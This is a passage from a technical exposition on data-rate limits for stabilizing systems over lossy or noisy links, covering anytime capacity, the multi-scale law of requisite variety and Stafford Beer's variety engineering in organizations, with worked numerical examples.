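Minero and colleagues used entropy power to prove that no other code can do better. The entropy power of a variable is the variance of a Gaussian variable with the same entropy, and the average squared deviation cannot be smaller than it. A message of R bits divides the entropy power by at most 4^R on average, the dynamics multiply it by λ², and each disturbance adds at least its own entropy power. If λ² E[4^(−R)] is 1 or more, the entropy power grows without limit, and so does the average squared deviation. Minero and colleagues also built an adaptive quantizer that works whenever λ² E[4^(−R)] is less than 1, even if the disturbances have no maximum size.

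The following links all carry two bits per step on average, twice the error-free minimum for λ = 2:

| Bits per step | λ² E[4^(−R)] for λ = 2 | Average squared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0.25 | Bounded |
| 1 or 3, equally likely | 0.53 | Bounded |
| 0 or 4, equally likely | 2.01 | Unbounded |

The last link would work if it alternated strictly between 0 and 4 bits, because the interval would shrink to a quarter of its length every two steps. When the number of bits is random, the link sometimes carries nothing for many steps in a row, and on average the later four-bit messages don't make up for the interval's growth.

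For a link that delivers r bits with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, the condition becomes

λ² (p + (1 − p)/4^r) < 1.

With λ = 2, the largest tolerable loss rates are as follows:

| Bits per message | p must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | No value works |
| 2 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 3 | 5/21 ≈ 0.238 |
| 4 | 21/85 ≈ 0.247 |
| Unlimited | 1/4 = 0.250 |

Beyond three or four bits, longer messages hardly help. A link that loses 30% of its messages fails even if each message has 100 bits and the link delivers an average of 70 bits per step. Longer messages may also be more likely to get lost. *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) notes this drawback for packets that contain several control inputs. Such packets also take longer to reach the actuator.

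### Losses that come in bursts

Fading on a wireless link often lasts for several steps. If R stays the same for blocks of n steps and then changes independently, Minero and colleagues' condition is

λ^(2n) E[4^(−nR)] < 1.

With λ = 2, unlimited bits per message and blocks of five steps, p must be below 1/4⁵, or about one in a thousand. As the blocks get longer, the condition approaches the requirement that even the lowest possible rate exceed log₂ λ, which a link that sometimes carries nothing cannot meet because its lowest rate is zero.

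The one-metre inverted pendulum from the previous section shows why faster sampling may not help. At two samples per second, the pendulum's lean grows by a factor of about 4.8 between samples, so the link must lose fewer than 4.4% of the messages. At ten samples per second, the limit rises to about 53% if the losses are independent. But if each fade lasts half a second, it blocks five messages in a row, and the limit is 4.4% again.

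When a system has several unstable directions and each message can carry unlimited bits, the fastest-growing direction determines the condition on p. For eigenvalues of 3 and 1.5, the condition is p < 1/9, the same as for 3 alone, because a lost message affects both directions at once and the first grows faster. In the error-free case, the minimum rate depended on the product of the eigenvalues. With limited bits per message, the sensor must also divide them between the directions, and Minero and colleagues' necessary and sufficient conditions coincide only in special cases.

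These limits assume that p is known, but an engineer usually has to estimate it from a sample of messages. *Learning Control for LQR with Unknown Packet Loss Rate* (2025) examines controllers designed from such an estimate to minimize a quadratic cost. The closer the true loss rate is to the critical one, the more accurate the estimate has to be for the controller to stabilize the system. If the true rate is low enough, a controller designed from any estimate below the critical rate stabilizes the system.

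### Anytime capacity

The controller can detect when a message is lost, but a noisy link can also flip a digit without any sign of it. The controller then makes a wrong correction, and the resulting error grows by a factor of λ at every step until the controller detects it from later information.

Ordinary error-correcting codes do not solve this problem. A block code collects bits and sends them together, and the receiver decodes them after a fixed delay with a small probability of error. If the receiver never revisits its decision, the effect of a decoding error keeps growing. Longer blocks make errors less likely, but the deviation also grows for longer while the controller waits.

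Sahai and Mitter therefore require a code whose old bits become steadily more reliable while new ones arrive. At every step, the sender receives R new bits to transmit, and the receiver revises its estimates of all the bits so far. The code has anytime reliability α if, for every delay d, the probability that any bit at least d steps old is still wrong is at most

K × 2^(−αd),

where K is a constant. The anytime capacity for a given α is the highest rate at which codes can reach this reliability. The name reflects the fact that the receiver can ask for a bit at any time and gets a better answer the longer it waits.

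To achieve this, the sender must keep helping the receiver check old bits as it sends new ones, so it cannot finish with one group of bits before starting the next. On a link that only loses messages, the sender can queue its bits and repeat each one until the receiver acknowledges it. On a link that flips digits, each transmitted digit can depend on the whole history of bits, so a wrong estimate of an old bit conflicts more and more with the digits that arrive later.

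The required α follows from the growth of the error. A mistake about a bit that is d steps old causes a deviation of roughly λ^d. If the average of |x|^η has to stay bounded, such mistakes contribute about λ^(ηd) × 2^(−αd), which shrinks with d only if

α > η log₂ λ.

If λ = 2 and the average squared deviation has to stay bounded (η = 2), α must exceed 2, so the probability of error has to fall by more than a factor of four with each step. If only the average size of the deviation has to stay bounded (η = 1), a factor of more than two is enough. The link that loses messages with probability p but puts no limit on their length delivers nothing for d steps with probability p^d, so its α is log₂(1/p). For η = 2, the condition again gives p < 1/λ².

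### Turning a controller into a code

Sahai and Mitter proved that this kind of reliability is necessary by showing that any successful controller can serve as an anytime code:

1. The sender simulates the unstable system and adds the message bits to it as small disturbances.
2. The receiver runs the controller on whatever comes out of the noisy link. The sender also sees these outputs, so it can work out the same corrections and apply them to the simulation.
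3. Since the controller keeps the simulated deviation small, its corrections must nearly cancel the accumulated effect of the bits. The receiver can therefore read the bits from the corrections.
4. After d steps, the system has amplified the effect of a bit by λ^d. The receiver misreads the bit only if the deviation is of about this size.
5. If the average of |x|^η is bounded, the probability of such a large deviation is at most a constant divided by λ^(ηd), which is the required reliability.

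The link's anytime capacity must therefore be at least log₂ λ for α = η log₂ λ and a sender that sees the link's outputs.

Conversely, an anytime code with enough rate and reliability can stabilize the system if the sensor has access to the link's output. The sensor computes the corrections that a controller with an error-free link would make and uses the code to send the bits that specify them. The real controller revises its estimates of these bits at every step. When a revision reveals an earlier error, the controller calculates how far that error has moved the system and compensates.

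### Why Shannon capacity is the wrong measure

Shannon capacity is the highest rate at which a long enough delay can make the probability of error as small as desired. It does not require that probability to fall at any particular speed as the delay grows. Anytime capacity requires it to fall exponentially with delay, at a rate of at least α. For memoryless links with finitely many inputs and outputs, anytime capacity approaches Shannon capacity as α approaches zero. Shannon capacity is therefore the right measure only for a very weak kind of stability, in which very large deviations are rare but the average deviation may be infinite.

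Zero-error capacity, which allows no errors after some finite delay, is too strict a measure for most purposes. It is zero for a link that loses messages at random, because any number of messages in a row may be lost, yet a controller using such a link can keep the average squared deviation bounded. Zero-error capacity is the right measure when the actuator has limited force, because the deviation must then never exceed a fixed limit. A motor that balances a pendulum over a link that randomly loses messages will therefore eventually fail, even at a loss rate well below the critical one.

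Two links with similar Shannon capacities can differ greatly in how useful they are to a controller. If the noise is Gaussian and the sender sees the link's outputs, the probability of error can fall so fast that the anytime capacity equals the Shannon capacity for every α. A controller can thus stabilize a system with λ = 2 over a Gaussian link with a capacity of 1.5 bits per step, but it cannot keep the system's squared deviation bounded over the lossy link that averages 70 bits.

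A link that flips one digit in a hundred is between these cases. Over d steps, any particular pattern of outputs has a chance of at least 0.01^d, so no code can make errors rarer than that. With λ = 1.5, the average of |x|¹² is therefore infinite with any controller, although lower powers may have finite averages.

Shannon capacity still sets a lower limit on the achievable control cost. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (2025) proves for nonlinear and continuous-time systems that a link cannot achieve a given control cost if its capacity with feedback to the sender is below the information rate that the cost requires. A link with enough capacity may still fail, because it reaches that capacity only with inputs that carry as much information as possible, whereas the controller needs as little as possible for the given cost, and these aims usually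 conflict.

### Uncertainty about the system itself

So far the sensor and controller have known λ exactly. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, considered systems for which they know only a range, from λ₀ − ε to λ₀ + ε. Suppose a message tells the controller that x is between b and c, both positive. After one step, the possible values span a length of

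(λ₀ + ε)c − (λ₀ − ε)b = λ₀(c − b) + ε(c + b).

The last term is larger for intervals far from the target, so intervals of equal length no longer stretch by the same amount. The best quantizer uses shorter intervals farther from the target, so that all intervals have the same length one step later.

With λ₀ = 3, ε = 0.5 and no disturbances, the factor lies between 2.5 and 3.5. If the sensor and controller are given its exact value, four messages are enough for any factor in that range. If they are given only the range, they need five messages with the best quantizer and six with equal intervals. Okano and Ishii's formula gives a minimum of 2.04 bits per step for the uncertain factor, compared with 1.81 for a known factor of 3.5, so planning for the worst value in the range is not enough.

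The bound applies to controllers that use the whole range of λ at every step. If λ is constant, a controller could narrow the range by comparing its predictions with what happened. Okano and Ishii acknowledge that more general estimation methods may need a lower rate.

Some uncertainty is too large for any data rate to overcome. Even if the controller knows x exactly, its best correction can leave a deviation of ε|x|, so ε must be less than 1. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain*, found a similar limit for systems in which x is multiplied by a new random factor at every step. No data rate can keep the average squared deviation bounded if the factor's variance is above 1. If the variance is below 1, some fixed finite rate is enough, even if the factor has no maximum, provided that extreme values of the factor and the disturbances are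 rare enough.

Lost messages make uncertainty about λ more costly. With unlimited bits per message, a delivered message leaves a deviation of up to ε|x|, and a lost one lets the interval of uncertainty grow by up to λ₀ + ε. In Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, the condition is therefore

p(λ₀ + ε)² + (1 − p)ε² < 1.

With λ₀ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the link must lose fewer than one message in eight. It could lose almost one in four if λ were known to be 2, and almost one in six if λ were known to be 2.5.

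### Nonlinear systems

A nonlinear system may stretch deviations strongly in one place and shrink them in another, so it has no single set of eigenvalues. Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004), in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, replaced the eigenvalues with a count of how finely the controller must distinguish starting states to keep the system in a chosen region. They considered systems without disturbances and defined the count as follows:

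1. Cover the region with overlapping sets. Assign each set a fixed series of control inputs that brings every state in it back inside the region after a certain number of steps.
2. Run the system through many such cycles and record which set contains the state at the start of each. Every possible record corresponds to a group of starting states.
3. Find the smallest number of these groups that covers the whole region. For long runs of T steps, this number grows roughly as 2^(hT).
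4. Choose the sets and inputs to make h as small as possible. The smallest value, or the limit that h can approach, is the topological feedback entropy, in bits per step.

Nair and colleagues proved that no controller can keep the state in the region at a data rate below the feedback entropy, and that some controllers can do so at rates as close to it as desired. Feedback entropy is defined without reference to a sensor, code or link, so it is a property of the system and the region.

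Colonius and Kawan introduced a closely related quantity, invariance entropy, for continuous time. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) describes it as the growth rate of the smallest list of control sequences that contains a suitable one for every starting state. For a one-dimensional linear system, this rate is again log₂ λ.

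Nair and colleagues' simplest nonlinear example is the tent map, to which a controller can add a correction:

next x = 2x if x is at most ½, and 2(1 − x) otherwise.

The distance between nearby points doubles at each step, so an observer who wants to predict x needs one new bit per step, which is the map's ordinary topological entropy. But x stays between 0 and 1 even without corrections, so a controller that only has to keep it there needs no information, and the feedback entropy is zero.

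The minimum rate changes if x has to settle at the fixed point ⅔. Near a fixed point, this rate is the sum of log₂ |λᵢ| over the unstable eigenvalues of the linear approximation. The tent map has a slope of −2 at ⅔, so the controller needs one bit per step. The earlier figure of 0.83 bits per step for the logistic map comes from the same formula. The minimum rate therefore depends on the acceptable set as well as the system.

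Kawan and Yüksel extended the counting to systems with random disturbances. They counted the control sequences needed to keep the state in a set, with a given probability, for a given share of the time. For some nonlinear systems, their lower bound on capacity depends on how much time the state spends in regions that the dynamics stretch strongly. They also derived bounds for noisy links, but only for a simple class of one-dimensional systems.

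*Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (2026) uses invariance entropy in controller design. The aim is to divide a region into parts and give each part one control signal that keeps every state starting there inside the region until the next sample, using as few different signals as possible. Every state in the region must have at least one control that keeps it inside, or even infinitely many signals are not enough.

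Ordinary invariance entropy lets the state stray outside the region by an arbitrarily small margin, while the strict version allows no margin. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (2026) settles a question that had been open for more than fifteen years by constructing a system for which both rates are finite but different. Even an arbitrarily small tolerance can therefore change the data rate a controller needs. The paper also proves that a tiny change to the set of starting states can make the strict rate drop by a fixed amount.

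## The law for systems whose parts must act together

Ashby's law concerns the number of responses a regulator can make, regardless of how many of its parts must act together to make them. Two people who cannot cooperate may be able to move many small objects, but they cannot move a couch. They have enough variety, since the couch calls for only a few different movements, but they cannot make those movements together. The scale of a behaviour is the number of parts that take part in it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, use the couch example to argue for a multi-scale law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough variety at every scale.

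The couch example is consistent with Ashby's law, which gives only a necessary condition for success. The multi-scale law gives a stricter one. Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist at the New England Complex Systems Institute, had already proposed a version of it in *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004).

### Complexity profiles

A complexity profile gives the amount of information in a system's behaviour at each scale. In simple cases, the information at scale k is the information that at least k parts share.

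Suppose ten people push a heavy crate, and each is equally likely to push left or right. If they push independently, it takes ten bits to describe what they do. Nobody's push reveals anything about anyone else's, so the profile is ten bits at scale 1 and zero at every larger scale. If they all copy one leader, a single bit describes all ten pushes. All ten people share this bit, so the profile is one bit at every scale from 1 to 10. Smaller teams, whose members all push the same way, come in between:

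| Arrangement | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scales 3 to 5 | Scales 6 to 10 | Sum over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent people | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Five independent pairs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two independent teams of five | 2 | 2 | 2 each | 0 | 10 |
| Ten people acting as one | 1 | 1 | 1 each | 1 each | 10 |

The sum is the same in every row. Bar-Yam proved this sum rule in general for an early kind of profile in *Multiscale Complexity / Entropy*. The complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the parts' individual entropies, so parts can gain variety at large scales only by losing some at small scales. The ten independent people all push the same way only once in 512 tries on average. The ten who copy a leader always push the same way, so they can never push ten small crates in different directions.

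The tradeoff applies when the behaviour of each individual part is fixed. More people, or more options per person, would raise the total. A group can also work separately at some times and together at others. If the ten copy a leader half the time and push independently the other half, their behaviour has about 6.5 bits at scale 1, which leaves 3.5 bits for the larger scales.

### Matching each part to its own task

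To turn this into a law, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam had to define success for a regulator with several parts. They call the regulator the system and the disturbances its environment. Each part i makes a response rᵢ to a disturbance dᵢ, which includes only the differences that require a different response from that part. If several parts must respond to the same event, it appears in each of their disturbances.

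Ashby's entropy law implies that, without buffering, a perfectly steady outcome requires H(D|R) = 0. The regulator's overall response must then determine the disturbance, so H(R) is at least H(D). Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam require this of every part separately:

H(dᵢ|rᵢ) = 0 for every i.

A system that meets this condition matches its environment. For example, two thermostats match two rooms if the setting of each shows whether its own room needs heat. If an electrician connects each thermostat to the sensor in the other room, the two settings together still show what both rooms need, so H(D|R) is zero. But if the rooms' needs are independent, neither setting shows anything about its own room, so the thermostats do not match the rooms.

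Matching doesn't guarantee success, because a thermostat that always does the opposite of what its room needs also meets the condition. The parts must also all be the same size, so Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam treat a part twice the normal size as two parts that always behave identically.

### Why the earlier profile failed

Bar-Yam's early profile obeys the sum rule but can be negative. For three parts, its formulas are:

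- scale 1: the entropy of all three together
- scale 2: the entropies of the three pairs, minus twice the entropy of all three
- scale 3: the entropies of the single parts, minus those of the pairs, plus that of all three.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, Bar-Yam (2004) applied them to three bits that always contain an odd number of 1s. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. All three therefore have 2 bits of entropy, as does each pair, and each single bit has 1. The profile is 2 bits at scale 1, 6 − 4 = 2 bits at scale 2, and 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit at scale 3. For ten bits with the same constraint, his general formula gives values ranging from −126 bits at scale 5 to +126 bits at scale 6, although the whole system has only 9 bits of entropy.

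Bar-Yam argued that the negative values are not a flaw, because they reflect a constraint on the whole that is not visible in any smaller group. He compared it to an organization with a fixed total budget, where one department can get more only if another gets less. This may be a reasonable description of such a system, but the multi-scale law cannot hold if negative values are allowed. An environment that never changes requires no particular response, so every system matches it, and the environment's profile is zero at every scale. The three bits match this environment, yet their value at scale 3 is −1 bit, below the environment's zero.

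Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out a related problem: adding parts to a system can lower its early profile at large scales, even if the existing parts stay the same. Before their paper, the multi-scale law had been proved only for systems like those in the table, which consist of independent teams whose members behave identically.

### The new profile and the proof

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's solution was to define scale by cutting the system up. At scale 1 all the parts are in one group. One cut divides them into two groups, another cut divides one of these again, and so on until every part is alone. The complexity C(1) is the entropy of the whole system. For every larger n, C(n) is the mutual information between the two groups that the latest cut separated:

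C(n) = I(A₁;A₂).

For the ten people who copy a leader, each cut separates two groups that share one bit, so the profile is again one bit at every scale up to 10. The three bits with an odd number of 1s now have the profile 2, 1, 0 at scales 1, 2 and 3. The profile is never negative, because mutual information is never negative. The sum rule still holds, because each cut raises the total of the groups' separate entropies by the information the two new groups share.

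The multi-scale law is that if a system matches its environment, its complexity is at least as large as the environment's at every scale, provided that the same cuts divide both. The proof has three steps:

1. Each response determines its own disturbance, so any group of responses determines the corresponding group of disturbances.
2. At scale 1 this gives H(R) ≥ H(D), as in Ashby's law.
3. At a larger scale, a cut separates the responses into groups A₁ and A₂ and the disturbances into groups B₁ and B₂. Since A₁ determines B₁ and A₂ determines B₂, any information that B₁ and B₂ share is also shared by A₁ and A₂. Therefore I(A₁;A₂) ≥ I(B₁;B₂).

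The main idea, from the third step, is that two groups of responses must be at least as strongly related to each other as the disturbances they must handle. The proof does not depend on where the cuts fall, so the law holds for every series of cuts. It also holds for any selection of the parts, so divisions within the system must fit divisions in the environment.

If the crate is equally likely to have to go left or right, all ten people face the same disturbance, so the environment's profile is one bit at every scale up to 10. Ten people who push independently easily satisfy Ashby's condition, because they have 10 bits and the environment has 1. But at scale 2 they have 0 bits and the environment still has 1, so they cannot match it.

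The law concerns how the parts of a system behave, regardless of what makes them behave that way, so it cannot show that the parts have to communicate. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of two rooms that happen to get cold at the same time. Two unconnected thermostats will then behave alike, and they can match the rooms. Similarly, ten people who can all see which way the crate has to go don't need a leader.

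### A hierarchy of seven people

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate the tradeoff with a leader who has two subordinates, each with two subordinates of their own. Each of the seven people makes three choices. If we count each choice as one bit, the complexities at all scales add up to 21 bits. When everyone copies the leader's every choice, the complexity is 3 bits at every scale up to 7. Giving the lower levels some autonomy raises the complexity at small scales and lowers it at large ones.

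For instance, suppose that everyone copies the leader in one choice and makes the other two independently. The profile is then 15 bits at scale 1 and 1 bit at each scale from 2 to 7, which again adds up to 21. This group can behave in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different ways, compared with eight for the strict hierarchy, in which everyone copies the leader in everything. But it has only two responses that coordinate all seven people, while the hierarchy has eight.

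In *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, Bar-Yam used his version of the law to argue that central control and planning are inadequate for many complex social problems, with the military, healthcare and education as examples. The 2025 theorem is more neutral between central and local control. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that a single national education policy cannot suit towns with different needs, but that towns would do badly if each set its own policy on international trade. Whether central or local control fails depends on how the disturbances in different places are related, and this cannot be worked out from the theorem.

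### The law of requisite complexity

Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, credits Bar-Yam with observing that variety can be seen as a synonym for complexity. He restates Ashby's law as a "law of requisite complexity", under which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. Taken literally, this claim is false, and the water bath is a counterexample. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam avoid the problem by counting two states of the environment as different only when they require different responses.

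Gershenson also measures complexity differently. He multiplies a normalized entropy by a measure of order that falls as the entropy rises, so both complete order and complete randomness have zero complexity. A controller that uses eight responses equally often has zero complexity by this measure, although it has the full 3 bits of variety. Ashby's proof therefore does not apply to Gershenson's measure.

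In a traffic model whose lights adjust themselves to the vehicles, Gershenson divided the complexity of the lights by that of the traffic. The ratio was above one at almost all traffic densities, and the lights were furthest from the best possible performance at the densities where it fell below one. This suggests that the ratio is relevant to performance, but it is a single number for each density, so it cannot show whether the lights had enough complexity at each scale.

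### Profiles of real systems

To apply the multi-scale law to a real organization or organism, we would need a list of its parts, the probability of every combination of their behaviours, and the same information about the disturbances each part faces. Even the seven-person hierarchy has about two million (2²¹) possible combinations of choices. The new profile needs fewer calculations than the early one. For ten parts, it requires the entropies of 19 groups instead of all 1,023 possible groups. But one of the 19 is the entropy of the whole system, which is the hardest to estimate from observations.

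Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that profiles are useful when we know how the system and the environment each behave but not how they vary together. A mismatch between the profiles at any scale then shows that the system cannot match the environment. If we could observe the responses and disturbances together, we could check directly whether they match and would not need the profiles.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a real organization or organism. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam calculate profiles only for invented systems. They expect that exact profiles will usually be unobtainable and that people will construct qualitative ones instead. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014) propose genes, neurons and financial markets as applications in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, but they consider it impossible in practice to list precisely the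 components of any real physical, biological or social system. Bar-Yam (2016) calls the general approach "challenging to execute" in *From Big Data To Important Information*. His examples there, which include ethnic violence and food prices, rely mostly on known models of large-scale behaviour, and he acknowledges that researchers may find the right model without a complexity profile.

Another difficulty is that a system's profile depends on the choice of cuts. Suppose that two of four random bits are always equal and the others are independent. If the first cut separates the equal bits, the profile is 3, 1, 0, 0. If the first cut keeps them together and the second separates them, the profile is 3, 0, 1, 0, which has a bit at scale 3 although no three of the bits act together. NECSI, Bar-Yam's institute, advertises the framework as a way to reason about effectiveness "without relying on arbitrary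 coarse-graining choices", which is true of the theorem, because it holds for all cuts, but not of an individual profile. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam accept that profiles depend on the cuts, and add that their class of profiles may not be the best one.

They also write that the approach can identify systems that are "doomed to failure", but their definition of matching allows no mistakes. Suppose two rooms always need heat at the same time, and each thermostat independently makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred. The rooms share 1 bit and the thermostats only 0.86 bits, so the system has too little complexity at scale 2. Yet each thermostat chooses correctly 99% of the time, which may be good enough for the people in the rooms.

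## How organizations reduce and amplify variety

A company can face more situations than its managers could handle personally. Stafford Beer, a British operations researcher and management consultant, applied Ashby's law to this problem. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he called his method variety engineering. Managers use attenuators to reduce the variety that reaches them and amplifiers to increase the variety of their responses, until the two are in balance.

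### What each device changes

Under the counting form of Ashby's law, a manager can only reduce the variety of the disturbances or increase that of the responses. The entropy form offers more possibilities, because it includes buffering (K) and the inconsistency of the responses, H(R|D):

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

Common management devices affect different terms:

| Device | Example | Effect |
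|---|---|---|
| Rule | A company accepts orders in only three sizes | Lowers H(D) |
| Category | A support desk treats all lost passwords alike | Makes use of K |
| Sampling | A manager reads 10 of the day's 400 requests | Limits I(D;R) |
| Reporting by exception | Branches report only when they overspend | Limits I(D;R) |
| Delegation | A specialist answers technical questions | Raises H(R) |
| Tool | Software lets a clerk issue refunds | Raises H(R) |
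| Training | Staff learn which answer fits which request | Lowers H(R\|D) |
| Standing procedure | Every clerk answers the same question the same way | Lowers H(R\|D) |

The first four are attenuators and the rest are amplifiers. Of the attenuators, only the rule reduces the disturbances themselves, and it may turn some customers away. The others reduce what the manager learns about the disturbances, which saves the manager's time but limits the mutual information I(D;R) between the disturbances and the manager's responses.

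A manager who reads 10 of the day's 400 requests has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing a problem that affects four of them. If the problem continues for 20 days, the chance rises to 87%. Sampling therefore finds persistent problems, but the manager cannot respond to requests outside the sample.

Reporting by exception works well when exceptions are rare. Suppose each of 100 branches overspends on one day in a hundred. A daily yes or no from every branch takes 100 binary digits but has only about 8 bits of entropy, so a short list of the branches that overspent is enough. However, the manager cannot distinguish a branch with nothing to report from one whose reports are lost.

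Schwaninger and Ott (2023), in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, cite Beer's name for the most extreme attenuator, "sheer ignorance". They also describe an attenuator he suggested for river pollution. A factory takes in clean river water and discharges dirty water downstream, in more possible ways than an authority could ever check. If the authority makes the factory take its water from below its own outlet, the factory has to clean its discharge to protect its supply, and the authority has little left to check. Schwaninger and Ott admit that this ideal solution may not be feasible everywhere. It also works only for pollutants that harm the factory's own process.

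### A support desk with 20 answers

Suppose a company's customers send 400 kinds of request, all equally common, and its support desk has 20 standard answers. If each answer suits only one kind, the desk can handle 20 kinds, or 5% of the requests. It would need 400 answers to handle them all.

The staff then sort the requests and find that 300 kinds fall into 15 groups of 20, where one general answer suits every request in a group. The other 100 kinds each need their own answer. With 15 general answers and 5 special ones, the desk now solves 305 kinds. Each general answer leads to the same good outcome for 20 kinds of request, which is buffering in Ashby's sense.

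Next, the company appoints five specialists, each with 20 answers for 20 of the remaining kinds. The desk replaces its five special answers with five transfers, one to each specialist. It still has only 20 responses, but the company as a whole now has 115 answers:

| Arrangement | Responses at the desk | Answers in the company | Kinds solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for each kind | 20 | 20 | 20 |
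| After sorting | 20 | 20 | 305 |
| After sorting and delegation | 20 | 115 | 400 |

A request has log₂ 400 = 8.64 bits of variety, and sorting it into one of 20 equal groups preserves 4.32 of them. The other 4.32 bits are not needed to give a general answer, but a specialist needs them to choose among 20 answers. If the desk forwards only the name of the group, each specialist has to give the same answer to every request they receive, and the company again solves only 305 of the 400 kinds of request.

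Sorting does harm when it merges requests that need different answers. Suppose one of the 15 groups is late parcels. For 15 of its 20 kinds of request, the right answer is to wait three more days. In the other five, the parcel contains medicine and the company should send a replacement at once. Once the desk has recorded a request as "late parcel", 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain about which answer is right, and telling everybody to wait is wrong a quarter of the time.

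Managers who see only a daily count of late parcels cannot correct these mistakes, however many responses they have, because the count does not separate urgent cases from the rest. The desk could identify the urgent cases by asking whether the parcel contains medicine, but it would then need a 21st response.

The company can also lose its amplifiers. Schwaninger and Ott describe a firm that lays off staff in a recession and loses their knowledge. The remaining staff have too much to do, some burn out and leave, quality falls, and revenue falls further. This is a diagram of causes rather than a measured case, although they think some airlines and hotels went through something similar after their layoffs in the Covid pandemic.

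### Four million ways to run a catering business

Managers also face too much variety when they design the business itself. Schwaninger and Ott consider a catering company that has to make eleven decisions, including its products, prices, sales channels and region. With four options for each, there are 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 possible designs. If the company fixes four of the decisions in advance, 4⁷ = 16,384 designs remain. They recommend comparing a few complete designs by intuition instead of calculating. They warn that too narrow a range of products can be fatal, and that many firms have failed to manage too wide a range.

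If the company can settle each matter separately, it has to consider only 11 × 4 = 44 options instead of four million combinations. Ashby had used an extreme example to show how much time such a method saves: a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ that he estimated for the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. If the searcher could find out each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, the search would take just over four minutes.

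The method requires some way to rule out whole groups at once, so the parts of a machine or business must be largely independent. If the best price depends on the region, the product and everything else, the company cannot settle the price first and may have to compare complete designs.

### Beer's four principles of organization

Beer considered three parts: the management, the operations that do the organization's work, and the environment. His four principles in *The Heart of Enterprise* are, in substance:

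1. The varieties of the three parts tend to become equal. Managers should design the organization so that this happens with the least cost and the least damage to people.
2. Messages pass in both directions between management and operations, and between operations and environment. Each of these four channels must be able to carry relevant information faster than its sender produces it.
3. When a message crosses a boundary, someone or something has to translate it, which Beer called transduction. The translator must have at least as much variety as the channel.
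4. The organization must keep following the first three principles, without delays.

Under Ashby's law, a regulator with too few responses gets more varied outcomes, and this may continue indefinitely. The law therefore does not imply that varieties tend to become equal. Beer's principle adds that claim about organizations. For example, if the support desk solves only 20 kinds of request, customers with other requests may give up and go elsewhere. This brings the varieties closer together, but probably not in a way the company would have chosen.

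Balance may also require more variety outside the organization. Citing a 2011 book by Raúl Espejo and Alfonso Reyes, Gershenson writes that an environment sometimes has too little variety, and that a controller should then increase it.

Channels need spare capacity because requests arrive unevenly and specialists cannot save unused time for busier hours. Suppose the desk transfers an average of 50 requests an hour and the specialists can handle at most 50. An hour with 60 requests leaves ten waiting, even if only 40 came in the hour before. As a result, the backlog tends to grow.

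Translation can limit how many different responses an organization is able to make, even if its channels are excellent. If the desk's transfer form has 20 boxes and no space for comments, 400 kinds of request become at most 20 different messages, no matter how fast the company's network is. The same happens in the other direction when head office sends detailed instructions and the staff understand only that they should be more careful.

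The fourth principle also applies to the desk. If the company changes its products every month but revises its groups once a year, the staff will spend much of the year sorting new requests into outdated groups. Beer used these principles together with his Viable System Model, which describes five functions that an organization needs to survive.

### Residual variety

A manager does not have to match the whole variety of the environment, because customers and staff deal with most of it themselves. Residual variety is what they leave over for the manager. Schwaninger and Ott trace the idea to a 1989 chapter by Espejo and illustrate it with an online business:

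| Level | Transactions arriving | Dealt with there | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 500,000 | 490,000 | 10,000 |
| Organization | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 |
| Management | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Buyers and sellers complete 98% of the transactions without help. Staff resolve 97% of the rest, so only 300 transactions, or 0.06% of the total, reach management. From the manager's point of view, the two lower levels are what Ashby calls buffering, although the staff are also regulators.

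Schwaninger and Ott conclude that management needs at least 300 solutions, but they count transactions, whereas variety is the number of different kinds of case. Management might well need 300 solutions if each of the 300 cases had a different cause, but a single repair would solve them all if they came from one fault in the payment software.

The calculation also assumes that the lower levels recognize the cases they cannot deal with. Suppose the business overcharges one in a hundred of the 490,000 buyers and none of them notices. These 4,900 transactions count as settled, so none is among the 300 that reach management. A manager who wants to find such cases has to sample the transactions that nobody complained about.

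### How a small choice can appoint a larger regulator

A manager who chooses one specialist from eight applicants makes a selection of 3 bits. If the specialist then gets 20 requests a day, each equally likely to need any of 20 answers, the specialist makes 20 × 4.32 = 86 bits of selection a day. In the last two chapters of his 1956 book, Ashby explained how a small selection can lead to a much larger amount of regulation.

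Ashby began with very large systems, such as an economy, where a regulator of fixed capacity may have to decide which problems to neglect. He mentioned only briefly that a regulator could also lower its standards or increase its capacity, and was more interested in constraint, which makes the disturbances less varied than they seem. One common constraint is that the same few disturbances keep coming back.

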